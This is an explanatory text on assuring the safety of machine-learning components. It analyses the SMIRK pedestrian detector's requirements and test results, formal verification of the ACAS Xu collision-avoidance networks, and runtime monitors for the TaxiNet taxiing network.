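Paterson and colleagues outline how performance requirements could be derived for a stop-sign detector. The development team first decides how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be tolerable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. Dividing that figure by the number of signs on a typical 1,000 miles gives the tolerable probability of missing any one sign. The camera records each sign many times, so the frame rate and the decision software determine how many of those frames the detector must get right.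 Braking distance determines how far away detection must start. In their example, the detector must detect signs correctly in 95 per cent of frames within 80 metres, report a false stop sign in fewer than 1 per cent of frames, and locate signs with an error of at most 1.2 metres.

The hard step is going from signs to frames. A detector that is right in 95 per cent of frames might miss an occasional frame of every sign, which is harmless, or every frame of one sign in twenty. The average doesn't distinguish between these cases. Paterson and colleagues list the choice of precise metrics as an open question for AMLAS.

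### The data sets

AMLAS requires data that are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. For SMIRK, relevance meant images of a road within the ODD, taken from a car's point of view. Completeness included distances from 10 to 100 metres and speeds from 0 to 15 km/h. Balance concerned sex and age. Accuracy meant, among other things, that the box marking a pedestrian enclosed the whole person and was at most 10 per cent too large.

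Borg and colleagues generated all the images in the simulator. They ran 616 scripted scenes with each of eight digital figures, varying speed, direction and distance. In another 100 scenes, a simple shape crossed the road as a stand-in for objects that should not trigger braking.

| Data set | Pedestrians | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, man in business clothes, woman in business-casual clothes | Cylinder |
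| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business-casual clothes | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, child, construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

No figure appears in two sets, so the detector could not do well in verification by memorising figures from training. This is a strength of the design, but it also means that the detector learned to recognise pedestrians from three adult figures. The team compared the mix of figures with Swedish accident statistics and found that children made up 12.5 per cent of the data set and 12 per cent of pedestrian deaths. But all the images of children were in the verification set, so the training data did not reflect this balance.

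Paterson and colleagues recommend collecting verification data with an adversarial mindset and including more of the difficult but realistic cases than normal use would produce. SMIRK's 208,884 verification images show new figures in the same kinds of scene as the training images, so they test whether the detector recognises new people but hardly test it in new situations.

### Training and the out-of-distribution detector

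The pedestrian detector is YOLOv5s, a freely available network with about 7.5 million parameters. It draws a box around each possible pedestrian and gives the box a confidence score. A box counts as a detection if its score is above a threshold that the developers choose. A lower threshold finds more people but causes more false alarms. The team chose 0.448, which kept false alarms within the limit on development data held back from training.

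The team scored each detection by dividing the area shared by the predicted and true boxes by the total area the two boxes cover. A detection counted as correct if the result was at least 0.5. A badly placed box around a real child therefore counts as a false alarm, although braking would be the right response.

The second network is an out-of-distribution detector, which estimates whether an input is unlike the training data. SMIRK uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code, here 1,024 numbers, and then reconstructs the image from the code. It learned from the development data, so it should reconstruct familiar things well and unfamiliar things badly. SMIRK averages the squared difference between the original and reconstructed pixels, and rejects the image if the average exceeds 0.004. The team set this threshold so that the number of rejected images roughly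 matched the number of outliers in the held-back data, where the only unfamiliar object was the cylinder.

At first the team fed the autoencoder the whole image. This looked promising for detecting nightfall or fog, but a simple shape took up so little of the image that the background outweighed it. The final version receives only the contents of the box, stretched to a standard shape.

This design leaves several gaps. The autoencoder examines only objects that the first network has already classed as pedestrians, so it cannot detect a person whom that network missed. SMIRK switches it off for objects closer than 10 metres, where it could not reliably distinguish cylinders from people. Most importantly, the autoencoder may reject a person as an unfamiliar object, in which case SMIRK does not brake and ignores that person for the rest of the encounter. The check therefore reduces ghost braking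 but increases the number of missed pedestrians.

### The test results

Engineers from a company that had not developed the model ran the verification tests.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the out-of-distribution detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False alarms per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
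| Five-image runs with two or more misses | at most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The largest position error was 12.8 cm, and the slowest image in the system tests took 52 milliseconds to process, so SMIRK easily met those two requirements. The table understates the detection rates because the team divided by all images, including several thousand with no pedestrian.

Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK met every requirement with the out-of-distribution detector switched on. Without it, the pedestrian detector had failed on false alarms, partly because it classified pyramids as pedestrians. But the team tested consecutive misses against a limit of 3 per cent instead of the 1 per cent in the written requirement. SMIRK exceeded the written limit with the out-of-distribution detector on, so neither configuration met all the written requirements on the verification data.

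The team also reported results for slices, which are subsets of the data that share some feature. Slices can reveal a weakness that the overall average hides. The percentages below are the share of pedestrians the detector found.

| Slice of the verification data | Detector alone | With the out-of-distribution detector |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 97.9% | 96.5% |
| Closer than 50 m | 99.8% | 96.6% |
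| 50 to 80 m | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Running | 98.7% | 96.7% |
| Walking | 97.6% | 96.5% |
| Partly outside the image | 84.0% | 78.1% |
| Child | 93.9% | 93.6% |
| Woman in business clothes | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Construction worker | 99.9% | 96.2% |

The figure for the child is low mainly because of size and distance. Beyond 80 metres, a child covers only a few pixels, and SMIRK detected 76 per cent of children. Within 80 metres, where the requirements apply, it detected 99.4 per cent.

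The detector performed worst on pedestrians partly outside the image. The team calls them "occluded", but the label covers only people cut off by the edge of the image as they enter or leave the view. The scenes contain no parked cars or bushes that could hide a pedestrian, so the results don't show how SMIRK would handle someone stepping out from behind one.

Switching on the out-of-distribution detector made SMIRK lose 2,762 correct detections within 80 metres, all of them closer than 50 metres, and 2,546 of these were of the construction worker. Each pedestrian figure appears in the same scenes, so the published counts imply that SMIRK missed him in more than 8 per cent of the images within 50 metres. The limit is 7 per cent, which SMIRK met only on average across the three figures. The result also casts doubt on whether SMIRK meets the requirement to find pedestrians whatever their appearance.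 Borg and colleagues analysed children separately, as the most troublesome slice, and found the results within the limits. They did not analyse the worker in the same way, and his results appear under the label "males" because he was the only man in the verification data.

These misses also cluster. SMIRK missed about 2 per cent of pedestrians within 80 metres. If those misses were spread at random, fewer than 0.4 per cent of five-image runs would contain two or more, but the team measured 2.3 per cent. The rule that a rejected object stays rejected probably explains much of the difference.

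### Testing the complete system

For the deployment stage, the team ran the whole system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, chosen from 2,430 possible combinations so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25, including the four with the construction worker, and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, a woman ran toward the car from 20 metres away and the car hit her at almost its full speed of 16 metres a second. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres away and braking cut the car's speed from 11 to about 3 metres a second.

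Both collisions counted as passes, because the test required only that SMIRK start to brake. This is a fair test of the detector, since no detector can shorten a braking distance, but a poor measure of how many people the system would protect. In 13 further scenarios with simple shapes, SMIRK never braked. The team repeated the scenarios with random changes of up to 10 per cent and got the same verdicts.

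AMLAS also calls for monitoring after deployment. Paterson and colleagues distinguish online monitoring, which checks the component's performance while it runs, from offline monitoring, which checks whether the safety requirements are still appropriate. They give the example of an AI tool for diagnosing prostate cancer. Use of the tool revealed that it could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the diseased tissue, a hazard that the original analysis had not included. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS for concentrating on development. Paterson and colleagues plan to extend AMLAS to continuous assurance, and say it also needs adapting for reinforcement learning.

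### ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, brought similar steps into car standards in December 2024. It is a "publicly available specification", which ranks below a full international standard. It adapts ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of AI systems and extends ISO 21448 to cover their performance insufficiencies.

Developers first have to decide which parts of a system fall under the new ISO/PAS 8800. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) does this for a network that estimates a battery's charge. It applies ISO/PAS 8800 to the network and the AI system around it, and keeps ISO 26262 for the rest. In SMIRK, the brakes and the radar calculation could stay under ISO 26262. Both networks would come under ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI that performs a function and AI that serves as a safety mechanism.

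For those parts, it adds several things to ISO 26262:

- **Requirements:** Developers derive them from sources that include a definition of the possible inputs and the weaknesses found in operation, as *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains.
- **Data:** A data set has a life cycle of its own, with a safety analysis, requirements, design, verification, validation and maintenance.
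- **Analysis:** Developers look for the causes of performance insufficiencies in the model.
- **Tools:** They have to justify their confidence in the software that trains the model.
- **Operation:** They collect data from vehicles in use, re-evaluate the safety argument periodically, and validate and approve a retrained model again before releasing it.

An assurance argument for the AI system combines these parts, much as in AMLAS. The sections on tools and operation cover more than Borg and colleagues had to do for a simulator. Hazard analysis is outside the document's scope, as it is in AMLAS.

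ISO/PAS 8800 does not set an acceptable miss rate. ISO says AI has too many uses, and is changing too quickly, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that the document assumes someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions. SMIRK likewise does not derive its 93 per cent from its vehicle requirement.

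### Three objections to the argument

A team can produce all 34 AMLAS items for a dangerous detector. Most of the items show that the team did certain work, and the test results show low risk only if the limits and the test conditions are right. SMIRK's scenario tests can't show that the risk is low either. Fifty runs with a pedestrian and no failure to brake would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, even if the scenarios had been a random sample of real traffic.

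But the process evidence lets others inspect the argument. Anyone can find the problem with the construction worker because the team divided its results into slices and published the counts. A single accuracy figure would have hidden it. That is a good reason to require process evidence, but not to accept it in place of a risk estimate.

Another objection is that people who build a safety case usually want it to succeed. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) warns that developers may set out to demonstrate that their system is safe instead of assessing whether it is. SMIRK gives some grounds for this concern. The team tested one limit at a looser value than it had written down, and examined the child more closely than the worker. Nothing suggests that the team meant to mislead, and it published the figures that show both. Separate engineers ran the verification, which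 protected the test data from the developers, but the same joint project wrote the requirements and chose the slices.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends that developers make the strongest case they can and that reviewers search for defeaters, meaning information that calls part of the argument into question. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) supports a systematic search, but notes that finding defeaters is laborious and relies on analysts who can share the same bias. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a written record of each defeater's rationale, assumptions and possible impact, even if the team dismisses it. For SMIRK, one card might record that the out-of-distribution detector rejects people whose clothes were not in the training data, and that the car then fails to brake. The team could still have accepted this risk, but would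 have had to record why.

The last objection concerns the simulator. Apart from drifting clouds, almost nothing in SMIRK's scenes varies unless someone scripts it. The data therefore include very few objects other than pedestrians, which Borg and colleagues consider a particular weakness of simulated data. All the pedestrians share one radar signature and all the shapes share another, so the radar results may also be unrealistic. The team did not test SMIRK on real images. In earlier work, members of the team ran nearly identical scenarios in two simulators and got considerably different results, so it is hard to trust either simulator to predict performance on a real road. The team expects SMIRK's requirements to carry over to a real car, and the data and deployment stages to change the most.

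## Proving properties of a neural-network controller for drones

SMIRK's verification set contained 208,884 images, but good results on all of them would not prove what the detector does with a new image. For some networks, engineers can instead use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a model has a stated property for every input in a stated set. A standard test case is a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft.

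### ACAS Xu and its 45 networks

ACAS Xu belongs to a family of systems designed to improve on TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that all large commercial aircraft must carry. Its designers calculated a score for each possible advisory in a very large number of situations and stored the scores in a table. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and issues the advisory with the best score. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out that a wrong advisory could turn the aircraft toward the other aircraft.

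The table needed more than 2 GB of memory, a lot for certified aircraft computers, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the scores. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the resulting 45 networks take up less than 3 MB. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that they performed as well as the table in simulation. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) instead proposes shrinking the table without any learned component, by storing it as a branching structure of yes-or-no questions.

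The system has seven inputs:

| Symbol | Input | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance to the intruder | feet |
| θ | direction of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading | radians |
| ψ | heading of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading | radians |
| v_own | the aircraft's own speed | feet per second |
| v_int | the intruder's speed | feet per second |
| τ | time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation | seconds |
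| a_prev | previous advisory | |

There are five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left and weak right (turns at 1.5 degrees a second), and strong left and strong right (3 degrees a second). The developers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and τ (nine values), so each network takes only the first five inputs in the table. It outputs a score for each advisory, and the advisory with the lowest score is chosen. Each network has 300 hidden units and about 13,000 parameters, which makes it much smaller than SMIRK's pedestrian detector.

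### One property in words and symbols

Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties that the networks should have. According to the third, a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. In symbols, where s is the score of an advisory:

If 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then s(clear of conflict) > min[s(weak left), s(weak right), s(strong left), s(strong right)].

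An angle of 0.06 radians is about 3.4 degrees, and a relative heading of 3.10 radians or more means the aircraft are flying in almost exactly opposite directions. The property applies to 42 of the networks. The other three are for aircraft with a large vertical separation and no turn in progress.

This requirement is precise but weak, because proving it rules out one glaring error but does not rule out a collision. The aircraft are closing at more than 1,900 feet per second, so they meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves an aircraft only about 20 feet sideways. A network that always turned toward the intruder would also pass, because the property does not specify which turn to make.

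### How a verifier works

A verifier is a program that searches for a violation of a property. Here, a violation is any input within the stated limits for which the network gives "clear of conflict" the lowest score. If the verifier finds one, it returns that input as a counterexample, which engineers can run through the network themselves. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

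The hidden units make this search hard. Each is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Once the verifier fixes which case applies to every unit, the network is linear and standard methods can solve the problem. But 300 units with two cases each allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

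Verifiers therefore calculate bounds to avoid most of the splitting. If a unit's input must lie between 2 and 5, for example, the zero case is impossible and the verifier can ignore it.

A network with two hidden units is small enough to verify by hand. It has one input x between −1 and 1, and it calculates:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose the requirement is that y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method, interval bounds, calculates the lowest and highest value of each quantity and uses them in the next calculation.

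| Case | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split, −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| First unit positive, 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| First unit zero, −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

Without a split, the upper bound on y is 2, which is too loose to settle the question because h₁ reaches 1 only at x = 1 and h₂ only at x = −1, and x cannot be both. Splitting the first unit into its two cases tightens the bound. If x is at least 0, then −x cannot be positive, so the bounds fix the second unit at zero without another split. In both cases y is at most 1, and together they cover every input, so the requirement holds. If the requirement had been that y never exceeds 0.8, the verifier would have returned a counterexample such as x = 1.

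The strongest current verifiers use straight lines as bounds instead of fixed numbers. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and gives y ≤ 1 without a split.

### Results from 2017 and 2026

Before 2017, specialised verifiers could handle only networks with about 10 to 20 hidden units. Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, allows a temporary mismatch between a unit's input and output while it looks for a solution, and splits the unit into separate cases only after correcting the mismatch five times. Once it had split about 10 per cent of the units, the bounds it had calculated were often enough to determine which case applied to each of the rest. Reluplex proved the head-on property for all 42 networks tested in about eight hours of computing. Proving a property about distant, slow intruders took 110 hours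 for 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on the other four.

Some of the counterexamples exposed faults in the networks and others exposed faults in the requirements, so even when a property is proved, someone still has to check that the requirement is right. After a "weak left" advisory, with a large vertical separation, one network was supposed to continue the turn or advise "clear of conflict". Reluplex found an input for which it did neither and its output differed from the original table, so the team planned to retrain it. Another property said that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the team accepted this because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory.

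Katz and colleagues also proved local robustness, meaning that a network gives the same advisory for every input within a distance δ of a chosen one. They tested five inputs on one network with five values of δ. For three of the inputs, they proved robustness even at the largest value, 0.1. For another, they found a nearby input that produced a different advisory at δ = 0.05, but proved that there was none at 0.025. Such a proof shows only that the advisory stays the same near the chosen input, not that it is correct.

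Verifiers have since become much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 verifiers on common hardware budgets. The ACAS Xu part had 186 instances, each pairing one network with one property, with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. Three verifiers solved them all, proving the property in 139 instances and finding a counterexample in 47. One of the three, PyRAT, took less than three seconds on each of the first 45 instances.

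| Network's task | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Instances | Solved by the best verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advisories | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Keeping a quadrotor stable | 275 | 6 | 80 | 100% |
| Guiding a taxiing aircraft, using generated images | 203,000 | 4 | 60 | 100% |
| Classifying small photos (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
| Classifying small photos (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 89% |
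| Recognising road signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 45 | 80% |
| Classifying large photos (VGG-16) | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 100% |

An instance counts as "solved" if the verifier either proves the property or finds a counterexample. For the road signs, the best verifier found 36 counterexamples, and no verifier proved any property. The percentages also don't fairly measure how hard each kind of network is to verify, because the people who proposed the two small-photo benchmarks had removed the easiest instances.

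### From one decision to a whole encounter

Each of the ten properties concerns a single decision. In flight, the network issues an advisory, the aircraft turns, and a second later the network decides again based on the new positions. Closed-loop verification covers the network and the aircraft's motion together over a whole encounter. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) attempted this for the full range of speeds and directions.

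The assumptions favour the system. The sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each advisory exactly and immediately, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. A near collision means the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation. Each encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart, outside the system's range.

The method works backward from near collisions:

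1. The software rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before they reach the network, at first in steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. The network then has a finite number of possible inputs, and the software can simply run it on each one.
2. It divides all possible near collisions into 1,267,200 small groups.
3. For each group, it calculates where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, and keeps only the positions in which the network would have given the advisory that leads to the near collision.
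4. It repeats this step, going back a second at a time. If no earlier positions remain, the near collisions in that group cannot happen. If it reaches a starting position outside the system's range, it has found an encounter that ends in a near collision.
5. It replays that encounter on the original networks without rounding. If they avoid the near collision, it makes the grid finer and tries again.

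Within about a minute, this search found encounters in which the original networks also allowed a near collision. In one, a slow aircraft starts to turn as soon as a fast intruder comes into range, but cannot get clear in time. In another, an intruder is catching up from behind, and the aircraft is moving away from the intruder's path when the system turns it back. In STPA, that turn would count as a command given when it is unsafe.

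A third encounter probably involves an ordinary design error. A few seconds before the near collision, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right, just as the intruder's direction θ changes from −π to π. Both values mean "directly behind", but they are at opposite ends of the input range, so the network's input jumps even though the actual direction has barely changed. Bak and Tran tested only the networks, so their results do not show whether the original table has the same problems.

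They also looked for conditions in which the system is safe. They proved in 32 minutes that the version with rounded inputs has no near collisions when the aircraft's own speed is between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. At speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they found a near collision in the original system.

Simulation finds some of these failures too. When Bak and Tran simulated random encounters between aircraft at equal altitude, about 17 in every 1.5 million ended in a near collision. In 150 million such simulations, the fastest aircraft involved in a near collision was flying at 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a case at 882 feet per second. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, most batches of 1.5 million simulations found no near collisions.

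However, simulation can estimate how often failures occur, which the proof attempt cannot. One near collision in 88,000 random encounters might be tolerable, although these encounters were not a sample of real traffic and the figure is not an accident rate. A counterexample proves only that a failure is possible, but it is more useful than a rate to the engineer who has to fix the fault because it gives the exact conditions that reproduce it.

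### Why camera images are harder

Proof suits ACAS Xu because it has only five inputs, each with a physical meaning. An engineer can express "straight ahead and approaching" as a range for each input. A network that takes camera images has thousands or millions of inputs, and nobody can specify the set of all images that show a pedestrian, so a verifier can't be used to check the network's behavior over that set.

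The size of the network is a smaller obstacle than it used to be. The best verifier in VNN-COMP proved all 18 properties of a network with 138 million parameters. But these were local robustness properties, where an engineer starts with a photo whose label is known and proves that slightly changing some or all of its pixels does not change the network's answer. The engineer uses the photo in place of a general definition of what the network should recognize. A proof about a photo of a standing worker therefore does not cover the same worker crouching, which changes many pixels by large amounts.

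These proofs usually allow only tiny changes. Ladner and colleagues describe networks trained to withstand changes of up to 8 of 255 brightness levels in every pixel. This training makes the networks easier to verify, but they classify only 57 per cent of the unaltered photos correctly, and the verifier could prove a correct and stable answer for only about 35 per cent. Another benchmark instead allows the camera to move by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

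Some researchers reduce the number of inputs by attaching a second network that generates the camera image. In the taxiing benchmark, this network generates the image from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two that represent changes in the surroundings. A verifier can then cover a whole range of positions, and nine verifiers solved all 60 instances. But the proof covers only images the generator can produce, so it leaves out wet taxiways if the generator never produces one. Someone also has to argue from data that the generated images are realistic enough. Runtime assurance, in which a trusted monitor hands control to a simpler backup, avoids having to prove the network safe in advance.

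### Is the proved network the one that flies?

Most verifiers model a network as if it calculated with exact numbers. An aircraft's computer uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every result to a limited number of digits, so the order of operations can change the result. In common 32-bit arithmetic, starting with 100 million, adding 1 and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because rounding discards the 1. Subtracting 100 million before adding 1 gives 1.

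Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect and exploit details of the computer running them, and these networks misled every verifier tested. The result shows that proving a property for exact arithmetic does not guarantee it for the installed program. It does not show how often an ordinary network would violate a proved property, because the researchers designed these networks to mislead verifiers.

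The same problem affected VNN-COMP. Earlier rules allowed counterexamples to break the stated limits slightly, so one verifier could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 a counterexample had to respect the input limits exactly, and the organisers recalculated its output with one fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases could still give different results on another computer.

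One precaution against rounding error is to prove the property with a margin larger than any such error could be. Bak and Tran's method largely avoids the problem by running the actual network on every rounded input. This works if the computer used for the proof gets the same results as the one on the aircraft. The aircraft must also round its inputs in the same way, because the proof does not apply to a system that uses unrounded inputs.

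Verifiers can also have bugs. In the main part of VNN-COMP, eight of the 13 verifiers returned at least one result that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such result. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second and had none. But the organisers generally cannot check a claimed proof, so they accept it unless another verifier finds a valid counterexample. On one image benchmark, a verifier called ACT claimed proofs for all 200 instances, while the next best claimed 123. Nobody refuted any of ACT's claims, so all 200 counted. Ladner and colleagues want future verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check, which would restore the independent review that conventional assessment requires.

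### A proof as evidence in a safety case

In a safety case, a proof is evidence for one claim, in the same place where a test result would go. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, use a diagram format called Goal Structuring Notation, which also records the context of each claim and the assumptions behind it. These matter particularly for a proof, because it may not hold if any of its assumptions is false. Bak and Tran's proof could appear in a safety case like this:

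- Claim: the system never allows a near collision with an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.
  - Context: the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second.
  - Sub-claim: the networks with rounded inputs satisfy the claim in the mathematical model of flight.
    - Evidence: the proof by backward search.
  - Sub-claim: the installed system rounds its inputs in the same way and gives the same advisories.
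    - Evidence: a code review, and a comparison of outputs on the aircraft's own computer.
  - Assumptions: the sensors are exact, the aircraft turns at once, and it is enough to check the separation once a second.

The argument leaves out sensor errors and the time real aircraft take to turn. Positions are also checked only at intervals, so two aircraft closing at 2,400 feet per second could pass through the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between checks, though Bak and Tran explain how to extend the method to continuous time. An even bigger limitation is that the proof covers only speeds of about 1,100 to 1,320 km/h, close to the speed of sound. Very few drones fly that fast, so the proof, though valid, supports a safety case for hardly any real aircraft.

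The counterexamples are stronger evidence than the proof because they show that the prototype is unsafe at some of its intended speeds, even with perfect sensors and a cooperative intruder. An assessor could therefore reject the claim that it is safe at all those speeds without knowing anything about sensor errors or delays.

Yan and colleagues present a method for keeping such evidence up to date. Engineers usually run the verifier separately and cite the result in the safety case, so a later change to the software may not trigger a new proof. For conventional robot software, the method translates structured requirements into formal ones, runs the verification tools and puts the results into the safety case. A similar method would be valuable for neural networks, because retraining invalidates every earlier proof. With the VNN-COMP time limit, a developer could recheck all 186 ACAS Xu instances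 within six hours of retraining. The developer would also need to repeat the closed-loop proof, but the evidence about the sensors and the aircraft's turning would remain valid.

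## Runtime monitors and learning assurance for vision-guided aircraft

Formal verification cannot cover every image an aircraft's camera might record, so aviation engineers are developing two other sources of confidence. Runtime assurance pairs a camera-based network with a trusted monitor and a simpler backup, which limits the harm from the network's mistakes. Learning assurance governs how developers gather data, train the network and test it, which should make mistakes rarer.

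### TaxiNet

TaxiNet is an experimental neural network from Boeing that helps an aircraft follow the centreline of a runway or taxiway. From each image taken by a forward-facing camera on the right wing, the network estimates the cross-track error (the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres) and the heading error (the angle between its nose and the centreline). The version in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) has 24 layers. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) trains a much smaller network with 32 hidden units, which takes images shrunk to 8 by 16 pixels.

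A conventional controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) gives the rule as φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ, where p is the cross-track error, θ the heading error and φ the steering angle. If an aircraft is 5 metres to one side of the line and pointing 10 degrees away from it, the steering angle is −3.7 − 4.4 = −8.1 degrees, a turn back toward the line. If the network wrongly estimates both errors as zero, the steering angle is also zero. At a taxiing speed of 5 metres a second, the aircraft then drifts 0.87 metres further from the line every second.

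The harm depends largely on how long an error lasts. One bad image turns the wheel briefly, and the next image corrects it. But if the network always places the aircraft 3 metres to the left of its true position, the controller will settle on a line 3 metres to the right of the centre, which is twice the 1.5 metres allowed by Boeing's main requirement.

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes how a team at Berkeley tested TaxiNet against that requirement in the X-Plane flight simulator. Boeing did not at first tell the team which images it had used for training, so the team could not base its early tests on the training data. In many runs the aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centreline, and the team relaxed the requirement so that the aircraft had only to reach the 1.5-metre band within 10 seconds and stay there. The team found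 conditions in which the aircraft strayed well outside the band or left the runway, and used these failures to retrain the network.

### Closed-loop studies

Tests on separate images cannot show how errors build up, so several groups have analysed the camera, network, controller and aircraft together. Their methods differ mainly in how they represent the camera.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* uses an image-generating network, as does the taxiing benchmark of VNN-COMP. The paper proves that, on the generated images, the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and guides it toward the centre.

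*SAVER* (2024) reports a test with the same type of aircraft, airport, speed and steering rule, but with random noise on every pixel. The aircraft started 5 metres from the centreline and 10 degrees off course, and had 100 metres, or about 20 seconds, to get within 1 metre of the line. The analysis showed that its probability of doing so was below 90 per cent. This result is consistent with the proof, which covers only images from the generator, and those need not include such noise. A valid proof may therefore give little assurance about an aircraft with a slightly worse camera.

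*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) replaces the camera and the network with a table of probabilities. The researchers divided the aircraft's possible positions into a few classes, measured how often the network mistakes one class for another on a set of images, and used these rates to calculate how likely the whole system is to fail. The accuracy of the result depends on how representative the images are. A model that treats each error as independent will also understate the danger of glare, which can cause the same error many times in a row.

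*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* calculates which sequences of estimates would keep the aircraft safe, without modeling the network that produces them. The result applies to any network, and the paper proposes using it as a monitor during operation, which avoids having to predict every image in advance.

### How runtime assurance works

Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes how engineers at the avionics maker Collins Aerospace built monitors around a taxiing network. The engineers could not rule out unintended functions in the network, so they tried to ensure that any surprise inside it would not endanger the aircraft. Their system works as follows:

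1. The network estimates the aircraft's position and the controller steers.
2. Three monitors estimate the position by conventional means. One adds up GPS velocity, another looks for the painted line with ordinary image processing, and the last adds up acceleration from inertial sensors.
3. A selector picks the monitor with the most reliable estimate at that moment.
4. From this estimate, a contingency manager predicts where the aircraft would stop if it braked now.
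5. The contingency manager then commands normal speed, slow speed or a halt.
6. After a temporary intervention, another monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the training data, which helps to decide whether the aircraft can resume.

The backup in this design is braking, which works only while there is enough pavement left, so the switching rule has to look ahead. A state is recoverable if the backup can keep the aircraft safe from that state onward. At each check, the software must switch to the backup unless the aircraft will still be in a recoverable state at the next check, whatever the network does in between.

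Suppose the aircraft taxis at 5 metres a second with a heading error of 10 degrees, takes one second to react and then brakes at 1 metre per second squared. It travels 5 metres before braking and 12.5 metres while braking. If its heading stays the same, it drifts sideways by 17.5 × sin 10°, or about 3 metres. The monitor must therefore command a halt while at least 3 metres of pavement remain beside the wheels, plus a margin for its own position error. At half the speed, the aircraft needs 5.6 metres to stop and drifts about 1 metre. Slowing down gives the network time to recover and avoids some unnecessary halts. Those halts matter because an aircraft standing on a runway is a hazard.

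To test the design, the engineers deliberately trained one version of the network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. Both tests created distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. The monitors intervened in both cases and kept the aircraft safe. The tests show that the mechanism works for failures introduced on purpose, but not how often it would miss others.

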